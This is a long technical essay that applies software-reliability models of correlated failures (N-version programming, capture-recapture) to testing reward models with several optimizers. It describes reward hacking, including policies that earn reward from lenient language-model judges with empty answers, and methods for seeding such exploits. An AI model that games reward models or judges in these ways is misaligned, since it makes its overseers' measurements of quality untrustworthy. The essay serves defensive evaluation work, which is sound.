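The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but a vote among three of the agents' programs failed more often than a vote among three of the students', mostly because of one mistake that several of the agents' versions shared. The number of pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs and the totals for each language imply that 16 versions (eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal) all failed on the same 419 inputs. About a quarter of the possible groups of three include at least two of these versions and so fail on all 419 inputs. Those failures account for 107 of the 131 failures in the average vote.

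The mistake concerns two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Ron and colleagues found this mistake in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Only the programs from Codex, OpenAI's agent, had no failures.

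Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity in the specification, which asks for the angle formed by three points but doesn't say whether to use the interior angle or the one measured the other way round. Either works in exact arithmetic, but the supplied comparison function has limited relative precision, so the two can give different answers in borderline cases. Versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle the other way round and failed on some of those inputs.

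Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle conditions, and rewriting them would remove the disagreement. But the specification makes clear that the points only have to fit inside the circle, so the versions that used the circumcircle implemented a correct instruction wrongly. Specification weaknesses and programmer mistakes aren't always easy to tell apart, though. Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault, which also depends on rounding, on the students' weak understanding of numerical analysis.

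The two experiments generated their inputs differently, so their failure counts are only roughly comparable. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes rerunning several of the agents' programs with radar points drawn closer together. Three programs failed more often, at up to 3.9 times their original rate, but another failed less often. Using a different random seed changed the counts by only 10–20%.

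### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification may happen to make one mistake unusually tempting. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported a much broader experiment in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 language models, 224 programming-contest problems, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 20 edge-case tests.

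For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F_i and F_j of T tests, the expected overlap and its variance are

$$E=\frac{F_iF_j}{T},\qquad V=\frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

In the study, pairs of programs shared more failures than chance would predict, by an average of 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. For scale, if two programs each fail four of 20 tests, they would share 0.8 failures on average by chance, and sharing three would be 3.0 standard deviations above that. Part of the excess may reflect hard tests, since the formula treats all tests of a kind as equally difficult, but shared failures can make a vote among the programs fail whatever their cause.

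Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered. Write R₁ for the average share of problems that the individual programs solve, R_vote for the share that the vote solves, and R_ind for the share it would solve if failures were independent. Their measure is

$$\frac{R_{\text{vote}}-R_1}{R_{\text{ind}}-R_1}$$

The benefit of voting can be measured as a share of the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, voting solves 91%, and voting with independent failures would have solved 95%, then voting has delivered 3 of a possible 7 percentage points, or 43%. In the study, reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. Voting delivered 43% of the possible gain with three programs and 44% with five.

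The choice of model mattered most. The table shows what share of the possible gain three-program votes achieved when the programs came from the same source and when they came from different sources.

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The best combination, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Yet no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 on its own. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A weaker model that often fails on the same tests can lower the result of a vote.

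Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how values were arranged within it. Counting only the patterns would have greatly overestimated the variety of mistakes.

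The study left out the largest models, and stronger models might share fewer mistakes. The stronger models in this sample did fail more distinctively than the weaker ones, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### Several versions or one good one

Voting can help even when versions don't fail independently. In the 1986 data, a vote among three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version. In the June 2026 data, voting cut average failures from 387 to 131. In that data, 68% of three-version groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions.

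The second comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one version with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-version average. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures. A version that fails 1% of the time has only about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, so another 200 tests would probably have eliminated it, with much less work than running three programs permanently.

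In 1997 Hatton argued that three ordinary versions with a vote would usually be more reliable than one excellent version built with the same effort. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) points out that this depends on how the advantage of voting changes as versions improve. Littlewood and his colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst versions from the 1986 data. The advantage of voting fell from 19 times to 7 times when they removed the four worst versions, but rose to 92 times when they removed the 15 worst, which broadly supports Hatton's argument.

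The NASA data showed the reverse, with voting helping less when single versions were more reliable. Under one set of operating conditions, single versions failed 0.6% of the time and voting was 64 times better. Under the conditions where single versions were most reliable, failing 0.004% of the time, voting was only about twice as good. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that Hatton's rule can't be trusted in general, because developers can't easily tell in advance which pattern will apply. Knight and Leveson note that almost none of the university experiments compared voting with spending the same money on testing or formal proof.

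### Finding faults in the specification

Building several versions can also reveal faults in the specification. If two teams read an unclear sentence differently, their programs will disagree, and the developers can trace the disagreement back to that sentence.

Bishop considers the specification the main source of common faults in the early experiments. In one German experiment with reactor software, only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but specification faults made up ten of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Ordinary testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the specification faults.

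In a later project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. Comparing the programs exposed seven faults, all due to omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one program each, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and the other two appeared in two programs each. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a similar problem in the NASA experiment. Of the seven faults common to several programs, five were fairly easy to detect, and the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

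In 1983, Kelly and Avizienis varied the specification. They produced 18 programs from three specifications, one in English and two in more formal notations, and reported 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson note that the same person wrote all three specifications, so any misunderstanding of the problem could appear in each. Bishop's review finds that formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities. But using several specifications adds the risk that they differ in meaning.

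The NASA programming teams asked about 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the later flight-control experiment. In the later experiment, whenever a question revealed a problem, the coordinator sent every team a correction and checked that they had acted on it. No specification faults remained after acceptance testing.

Comparing versions is a better way to find faults than voting. A vote gives the wrong answer when two of three versions share a misunderstanding, but a tester who investigates every disagreement, as the Csmith researchers did, can still find the mistake. Bishop and colleagues reran the reactor project this way and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only if the majority outvoted it, and they detected 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks this difference may partly explain the lower figures.

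In the rerun, comparing the original "perfect" programs with newly written versions also revealed a fault that all the originals shared because the acceptance test had been wrong. But Bishop warns that independent readers are likely to reveal only inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in a specification. If the specification clearly states the wrong requirement, every team can implement it correctly and the versions will all agree.

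## The probability that every method misses the same flaw

A 1985 probability model gives the chance that separately written programs fail on the same input when some inputs are harder than others. The same mathematics applies to searching for flaws in a reward model, and it shows how much one can underestimate the chance that several optimizers all miss the same flaw.

### Why separately written programs fail together

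In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers, each writing a program to the same specification. For an input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on x, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on x. A high θ(x) means that x is a difficult input.

Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Once we know θ(x), learning that one program failed tells us nothing more about the other. But nobody knows which input will come next, so we have to average over all of them:

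$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. A variance is never negative, so the programs fail together at least that often. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. If we choose the conditions at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 we would get if the coins were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes it a little more likely that the conditions favour tails. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reasons the same way about two identical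 pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Shared failures remain a problem even when failure rates are low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and an average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program, but under their model it fails only about 100 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs under their model, while five would be enough if failures were independent.

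### From failing programs to missed flaws

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) turned this into a model of fault-finding. The faults in a single program replace the inputs, and θ is the chance that a procedure misses a given fault.

For a reward model, let x be a flaw and θ(x) the chance that a randomly chosen optimizer misses it. An optimizer has to produce a response with the flaw, and the oracle has to recognize the response as bad, so θ(x) should include the failures of both. If testers choose and run n optimizers separately, the average share of flaws that all of them miss is

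$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^n] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^n$$

Suppose that 80% of flaws are easy and 20% are hard, and that an optimizer has a 10% chance of missing an easy flaw and a 90% chance of missing a hard one. An optimizer then misses 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of flaws on average. The table shows what happens as testers add optimizers.

| Optimizers | Share all of them miss, if misses were independent | Actual share |
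|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 8.6% |

With four optimizers, the share of flaws that all of them miss is almost 30 times what the independence calculation gives. Testers would need 29 optimizers, not four, to get that share below 1%.

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first two runs, which together find 99% of the easy flaws. A flaw that four optimizers have missed is almost certainly a hard one, and a fifth optimizer of the same kind has a 90% chance of missing it too.

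Some flaws may have a θ of exactly 1. For example, if reviewers share the reward model's bias toward confident answers, they will approve overconfident ones whichever optimizer produced them. If 5% of flaws are like this, the share that every method misses can't fall below 5%, however many optimizers the testers run.

Adding optimizers can't make the pooled result worse, whereas adding programs to a majority vote can. Eckhardt and Lee describe a set of inputs on which 60% of programs fail. The more programs vote, the more likely most of them are to be wrong on those inputs.

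### Methods that find different flaws difficult

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the development methods differ. Each method then has its own difficulty function. Applied to optimizers A and B, with miss chances θ_A and θ_B, their result is

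$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when B tends to find the flaws that A tends to miss. Both methods are then less likely to miss the same flaw than they would be if their misses were independent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a reward model's flaws involve strange strings of tokens and half involve fluent padding. Token search misses the strings with probability 0.1 and the padding with probability 0.9, while PPO misses the strings with probability 0.9 and the padding with probability 0.1. Each method alone misses half of the flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss 25% of the flaws, but this pair misses only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Two runs of token search would miss 41%, because the second run also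 tends to miss the padding.

The same figures show that splitting a fixed number of runs between methods can greatly reduce the share of flaws missed. Four token searches miss 33% of the flaws. Three token searches and one PPO run miss 3.7%, and two of each miss 0.8%.

A mixed pair isn't always better than two runs of the same method. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is better when two runs of A would miss as much as two runs of B and the methods differ in which flaws they tend to miss. It's not enough for single runs to be equally good. Suppose a third method misses strings with probability 0.3 and padding with probability 0.7, so that it also misses half of the flaws on average. Two runs of this method miss 29%, while one run of it and one token search miss 33%. The third method is less specialized, so repeating it wastes less effort, and the token search mainly adds strings, which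 the third method already finds fairly well.

Nobody can assume the covariance is negative without measuring it. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports two correlations that Littlewood and Miller calculated from experimental data. The correlation was positive for the 1986 anti-missile programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, which the review calls rather contrived. Even when the covariance is positive, a pair of different methods can miss less than two runs of one method, as long as their difficulty functions differ somewhere. The review considers such differences almost certain between development teams.

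### A measurement from railway signalling

The 2000 paper includes data on two real fault-finding methods. Researchers put eight faults into each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. They trained computer science students either to read the code or to test it by running it, and used the results of 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it. For each fault, they recorded the share of each group that missed it.

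Checkers and testers often missed different faults. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what share of the faults a pair of people would miss on average.

| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
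| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair missed the least in both programs. In the first program, mixing the methods helped even though the covariance was slightly positive. In the second, the covariance was negative, so the pair did better than independence predicts.

The paper also shows that grouping faults can be misleading. A quarter of the faults involved the rules for labelling train routes, and checkers were much worse than testers at finding these. Littlewood and colleagues considered a program where such faults made up half of the total. Using only the average miss rate for each class of fault, they calculated that two testers would miss 19.2% and a mixed pair 19.4%, so mixing would bring no benefit.

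But class averages hide differences in difficulty within a class, and those differences make repeated use of one method ineffective. If we use the rates for individual faults instead, two testers miss about 23% and the mixed pair still misses about 19%. Someone who sorted a reward model's flaws into "length", "flattery" and "formatting" and used one miss rate for each could make the same mistake and expect too much from repeating one optimizer.

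### Estimating how many flaws remain

Testers can't directly count the flaws they miss. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and they address it with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group. If half of the second group carry marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

Software engineers use the same idea when two inspectors read a document separately. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of faults they find and m the number they both find. If the inspectors work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the second inspector should find the same share of the first inspector's faults as of all N faults. So m/n₁ is about n₂/N, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

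$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a reward model has 100 flaws, 80 easy and 20 hard, with the same miss rates as before. Each of two optimizers finds 72 easy flaws and 2 hard ones on average, or 74 in all. Both find the same 64.8 easy flaws and 0.2 hard ones on average, or 65 in all. The testers have found 74 + 74 − 65 = 83 different flaws, and the formula estimates the total as 74 × 74 / 65, or about 84. They would conclude that about one flaw is left, when 17 remain, nearly all of them hard.

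The large overlap misleads the formula. The optimizers agree because both are good at finding easy flaws, but the formula treats their agreement as a sign that they have found nearly everything. If f₁ and f₂ are the average shares of flaws that the optimizers find, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{f_1 f_2}{f_1 f_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}$$

A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high. With 100 flaws split evenly between strings and padding, the token search and PPO run described earlier would find 50 each and share only 9. The formula then gives 278 flaws, although the two methods have already found 91 of the 100. A small overlap can mean that many flaws remain or that each method finds most of the flaws the other misses, and the counts from two runs aren't enough to tell which.

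Experience with software inspections fits the first example better. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. They propose a correction based on earlier experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and the underestimation is substantial.

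Some estimators allow for differences in difficulty. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reports that most evaluations recommend one called the jackknife. In its simplest form, with k inspectors, it estimates the total number of faults by adding (k − 1)/k times the number that only one inspector found to the number already found. Four optimizers in the example would find 87 of the 100 flaws, including about 6 that only one optimizer would find. The jackknife would then estimate that between 4 and 5 flaws remain, when the true number is 13. It can't do much better here, because most of the remaining flaws are of a kind so hard to find that few turn up even once. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) instead uses the correlations between inspectors in the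 estimate.

A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a document with 30 faults, of which the inspectors find 20. The organization's rule is to inspect again unless they have found at least 57% of the faults. An estimate of 24 faults is 20% too low, but 20 is more than 57% of both 24 and 30, so the rule doesn't require another inspection in either case.

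El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 settings, varying the inspectors' abilities and the difficulty of the faults. Chapman's estimator, which corrects the Lincoln–Petersen formula for small samples, led to the best decisions about whether to inspect again and did better than the usual practice of never inspecting twice.

Stress-testers would probably set a higher threshold, which makes the error matter more. In the example with 100 flaws, the two optimizers have found 83% of them, but the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 99%. A tester who wanted to find 95% would stop too early. Chapman's correction hardly changes this, because the error arises from some flaws being harder to find than others, not from the sample size.

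### Which assumptions hold for optimizers

Both probability models need a list of separate flaws. In a program, a programmer can fix a fault and see which failures disappear, although even then the list isn't perfectly clear. With a reward model, it may be hard to decide whether long introductions and repeated conclusions are two flaws or one preference for length. Such decisions change the estimate. If two optimizers find ten flaws each and testers judge that five are the same, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 20 flaws in total, but it rises to 50 if stricter testers accept only two matches.

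The examples above count every flaw equally, but a developer may care more about how much harm each one causes. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas work if each fault counts in proportion to the failures it causes. If the hard 20% of flaws in the first example caused half of the harm, the flaws that four optimizers all miss would account for 33% of the harm instead of 13%.

The assumption that methods are chosen at random is more doubtful. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs are random draws from a population, but testers choose PPO or token search deliberately, and there is no obvious population of optimizers to draw from. The model fits repeated runs of one optimizer better, because the random seed varies from run to run. For different optimizers, Littlewood and Miller's model is more suitable because it treats each method as fixed and only the run as random.

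Another difference is that an optimizer can find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, whereas a program in Eckhardt and Lee's model either always fails on a given input or never does. Littlewood's 1996 paper extends the mathematics to pumps and other hardware, which may work one day and fail the next under the same conditions. The formulas keep the same form once θ includes this extra randomness, so the difference matters little.

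Both models also assume that, for any given flaw, one optimizer's success doesn't affect another's. Separate runs with separate seeds roughly satisfy this, even if they share a starting policy. If they do share one, the miss rates apply only to that policy, and best-of-n has a θ close to 1 for flaws the policy almost never reaches. Runs that share their findings break the assumption, so the overlap in what they find is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

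The miss rate for a subtle flaw can also depend on whether the reward model has an easier one, such as a preference for padding, so correcting for length may change all the other miss rates. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the earlier models as essentially static and extends them to programs that improve through debugging. It examines whether debugging might make each program more reliable but the programs less diverse. Repeated rounds of repair could likewise leave a reward model with mostly flaws that are hard to find, and miss rates from the first round would then be too low for later ones.

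Finally, the models give averages over many possible groups of runs, so a particular group of four could miss more or less than the 13% in the first example. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues stress that such averages can help with early decisions about how to build a system, but can't replace measuring the finished system. They also doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a real software project, since that would take many separately written programs.

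Estimating θ is easier for fault-finding methods, as the railway study shows, because many people can look for the same planted faults. Testers could measure θ the same way by running each optimizer many times on reward models with planted flaws, though hard flaws would take many runs to measure well. An optimizer that misses a flaw 90% of the time has a 35% chance of missing it ten times in a row, and it would then look as though the optimizer could never find that flaw.

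## What correlated failures imply for a test with several optimizers

Separately written programs often fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Optimizers can miss the same flaws for similar reasons. The case for running several of them against one reward model depends on four premises:

1. Optimization can reach the flaws that matter.
2. Unlike optimizers reach different flaws.
3. Testers recognize an exploit when an optimizer produces one.
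4. Few flaws escape every optimizer.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for a test that finds flaws. Testers also need premise 4 before they can treat a clean result as evidence that the reward model is sound.

### Reaching the flaws that matter

The outputs an optimizer finds depend on the starting policy as well as the reward model, so a test that finds no exploits with one policy may still find some with another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much the starting policy matters. They used GRPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging whether each answer was correct. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

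If the policy gives a certain empty answer with probability p, the judge accepts it with probability a, and each training step uses N responses, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

$$N\,p\,a$$

Lyu and colleagues call this the exposure. The original policy gave empty answers 19 times in 174,760 responses, so with their N of 256, even a judge that accepted every empty answer would have rewarded about eight in 300 steps. Each exploit that took over in later runs had first earned at least 234 rewards.

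To help the policy find the flaws, the researchers used a step they called seeding: they replaced some of the policy's own correct answers with empty ones and fine-tuned it on the resulting set. With the judge that was easiest to fool, exploitation occurred in all three seeded runs and in none of the three unseeded runs. Across the 12 main runs with exploitation, the first exploit to take over always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only six.

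Testers can therefore widen a test by seeding a copy of the starting policy. Empty answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, but shares of only 3% to 3.8% also led to exploitation in all six runs that tried them. However, seeding requires testers to know what to seed. A flaw found this way may also matter little to a developer whose policy almost never triggers it, although it could matter to the next developer who uses the reward model.

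Good answers that the reward model scores too low stay hidden whatever the starting policy, because optimizers move away from them.

### Whether unlike optimizers find different flaws

Optimizers that maximize the same score can still produce different results, because they search different text and often stop well short of the theoretical optimum. Tiwari and colleagues found a reward model that withstood token search but failed completely under GRPO. Optimizers may also converge in some cases, which would fit the similar quality curves that Gao and colleagues found for PPO and best-of-n.

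Testers may not need different optimizers to find different flaws, since Lyu and colleagues got different exploits from GRPO alone. With the judge held fixed, changing the random seed and the seeding changed which exploit took over first. In two other runs, they made the reward reject the exploit that had taken over before. Another exploit then took over, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

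One optimizer can thus expose several flaws if testers block each exploit and rerun the optimizer. Without blocking, the 12 exploited runs produced only 14 takeovers, because a successful exploit soon crowded out the others. Premise 2 is true in at least some cases, but nobody has measured how many more flaws testers would find by changing the optimizer if they already tried new starting policies and blocked exploits.

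### Recognizing an exploit

Testers can't observe true quality, and a judge trained on similar preferences may overrate the same padded answers as the reward model. No fixed benchmark can always confirm a repair, according to the audit-distribution theorem.

Finding a flaw is easier than confirming a repair, though, because a few clear cases are enough. Testers can look for them with exact checks, paired edits and human review. Wahi points out that new prompts and new judges solve different problems. New prompts can reveal that a policy has memorized particular cases, while a new judge can reveal that the policy has learned to exploit the old one. A test needs both, but even then, a flaw that fools every available judge will go unnoticed, however many optimizers produce it.

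### Flaws that escape every optimizer

Premise 4 has the least support. When the same flaws are hard for every method to find, shared misses are more common than they would be if the methods failed independently. They are less common when each method tends to find what the others miss.

Littlewood and colleagues could measure this for people checking and testing railway-signalling programs, but nobody has measured it for optimizers run against a reward model. Until somebody does, the test is much better justified for finding flaws than for certifying that few remain.

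### One success is enough

Voting fails when a majority of versions make the same mistake, whereas a test with several optimizers misses a flaw only when every optimizer misses it. If each of five optimizers independently has a 40% chance of exposing a flaw, at least one exposes it 92% of the time, but a majority exposes it only 32% of the time.

Pooling findings instead of voting also limits the harm a weak member can do. Nogueira and colleagues found that no voting team of language models beat the best single model, and Hatton's argument that several ordinary versions are better than one good one remains disputed. When findings are pooled, they always include everything the best optimizer found, however weak the others are. A weak optimizer does harm only by using compute or reviewers' time that the strong one could have used.

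When several optimizers find the same exploit, some of the testers' effort is duplicated, but the overlap helps them locate the cause. GRPO, best-of-n and a prompt optimizer share little code, so if all three return padded answers, a flaw in the reward model is a more likely cause than a bug in one of them. The cause could also be a habit of the shared starting policy, as with the keyword in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, so testers should check that removing the padding lowers the score. An exploit that many methods find is also a good candidate to fix first, because later training will probably find it too.

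Accepting a single success leads to more false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of good responses, a test that checks 500 good responses will produce about ten false findings. Testers should therefore confirm each finding with a second kind of evidence before counting it.

### What can make optimizers miss together

A flawed reward model can look sound if the optimizers all miss the same exploits. Overlap in the exploits they find is mostly harmless. The table lists conditions that several optimizers may share.

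| Shared condition | What all the optimizers may miss | How testers can vary it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Flaws in text it almost never writes | Use another model family or seed a copy | Extra fine-tuning, and a repeat of each search |
| Prompts | Flaws limited to certain topics or levels of difficulty | Add harder and less familiar prompts | Little compute, but more responses to judge |
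| Preference data | Flaws that the judge or starting policy learned from the same data | Use a judge and a policy trained on other data; the reward model's own data stays fixed | High if people must label new data |
| Access to scores only | Strange strings that are hard to find without gradients | Give token search the reward model's weights | Low for the developer; usually impossible for outsiders |
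| Budget | Rare exploits and those that develop slowly | Make some runs much longer | Rises in proportion to the length of the run |
| Judge | Flaws the judge shares with the reward model | Add exact checks, human experts or an unrelated judge | Often the highest, because people work slowly |

The difficulty of the prompts can affect whether a test finds an exploit. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. On a hard prompt, an accepted exploit is often one of the few answers to receive a reward, so GRPO gave it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on an easy prompt. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference. Best-of-n doesn't use advantages, so adding it to the test is one way to keep all the optimizers from missing an exploit for this reason.

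Preference data is the hardest condition to vary, because so many parts of a test can depend on it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches labelled text for features that predict the label, and applies it to RewardBench 2 without using a reward model. Apologetic refusals predicted the labels of safety questions almost perfectly, and markdown headers helped predict the labels of factual questions. A predictive feature isn't always a mistake, since a refusal may be the right answer to a dangerous request. But if the data behind both the reward model and the judge favoured headers, the judge would approve answers that scored well because of their headers, whichever optimizer wrote them.

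A budget can also be too small after the score has stopped rising. Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from 10 rounds to 100 on five sets of regulations. Most of the best scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing until the end. Many later plans used the same underlying trick as earlier loopholes while obeying the wording of the rules added to close them.

### Designing a test with five optimizers

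A test of one reward model could use GRPO, best-of-n, DPO, token search and prompt optimization. For DPO, the reward model would label new pairs after each round. Before the main runs, the testers would plant flaws in copies of the reward model and check which optimizers find them. They would also record how often the starting policy produces known exploits and how the reward model scores them, because GRPO will probably miss an exploit that the policy almost never produces.

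#### Matching the budgets

Optimizers use resources differently, so the testers should give each one the same total compute, counting tuning, failed runs and calls to the reward model. With 1,000 GPU-hours and five optimizers, each could get 200. Each should also get the same number of human reviews.

Step and sample counts are poor substitutes for measuring compute. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations, because attacks with a fixed step size often stopped improving long before they finished. An improved attack made more progress with the same number of iterations.

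Each optimizer's 200 hours should cover several runs with different seeds, and the testers should record the results at several points. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on real regulations, the first successful plan from evolutionary prompt search covered 43% of the known loopholes on average, compared with 34% for best-of-n. By the end of the budget both methods had found about 54%, so a single early measurement would have made evolutionary search look clearly better.

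An equal split also has some theoretical support. Littlewood and colleagues prove that testers with no reason to prefer one method to another, in any combination, should spread their effort as evenly as possible. With five runs and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. If one optimizer stops finding new flaws during the test, testers could give its remaining hours to the others. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest giving more processor cores to fuzzers that contribute more. Only the results from before the hours were moved would then compare the optimizers fairly.

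#### Equal score and equal KL divergence

Suppose the starting policy has an average score and true quality of 0. At 5 nats, GRPO reaches a score of 3 and a quality of 2.5, while best-of-n reaches a score of 5 and a quality of 2. Best-of-n has the larger gap between score and quality, but this may only be because it reached a higher score. If GRPO's quality has fallen to 1 by the time its score reaches 5, then GRPO exploits the reward model more than best-of-n does at that score.

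Comparing quality at equal scores shows which optimizer gets more of its score from the reward model's flaws. It also avoids subtracting quality from score, which makes sense only if both use the same scale. The scores must come from the same prompts, since a reward model may give higher scores to every answer on some topics.

Comparing optimizers at equal KL divergence is more practical, because a developer who plans to limit training to 5 nats needs to know what each optimizer does within that limit. Token search will usually exceed the limit, so its results belong in the comparison by score, with a note on how improbable its strings are.

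#### Grouping exploits into flaws

Five optimizers may return thousands of bad responses that come from only a few flaws. Different symptoms can also have one cause, as Nogueira and colleagues found in faulty programs.

Testers can group responses by which edit removes their excess score. They would first discard near-duplicates, then edit the suspected feature out of each remaining response and score it again. If cutting repeated conclusions removes the excess score from 40 responses, those 40 belong in one group. If cutting the repetition removes half of a response's excess score and cutting flattery removes the rest, that response exploits two flaws.

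In a similar process, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's preferences on 50 pairs of responses, filtered them using altered versions of the responses, and merged the rest into six possible biases. Testers can also use Liu and colleagues' measure, which is the smallest number of separate rules needed to close a loophole. If one penalty stops a whole group of exploits, they probably rely on the same flaw.

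People will still disagree about some cases. In Liu and colleagues' sample, two people judged whether plans and known fixes concerned the same loophole, and they agreed on 83% of the pairs. Estimates of the number of remaining flaws depend heavily on such matches, so the testers should give counts under both strict and lenient grouping.

#### Separating flaws from training bugs

The testers should save each response and score it again with a separate program that loads the original reward model. What they find determines the diagnosis:

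- If the score is high and reviewers confirm that the response is bad, the reward model has a flaw.
- If both the score and the quality are low, the training failed.
- If the new score differs from the recorded one, the test software probably has a bug.

They should also filter out faults that the starting policy already had.

Runs that find nothing need the same scrutiny, because a broken optimizer also finds nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a coding model used model-based judges when every attempt at a task failed, to determine whether the task was hard, its requirements were incomplete, or the environment or grading was broken. They also looked for identical or nearly identical programs that had received different grades. Testers of a reward model could apply similar checks whenever an optimizer barely raises the score.

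Wahi describes another useful check, including a few questions whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A policy that gives those answers may have gained access to the answer key. The match could also be a coincidence, so it should be investigated before anyone treats it as proof.

#### Reporting a clean result

If the five optimizers find nothing, the testers can report that these optimizers, with stated budgets, starting policies and prompts, produced no exploit that the named judges recognized. This doesn't show that the reward model has no flaws. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports on reward hacking state what they count as one case, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what is an exploit. If there are exploits, it also recommends reporting whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

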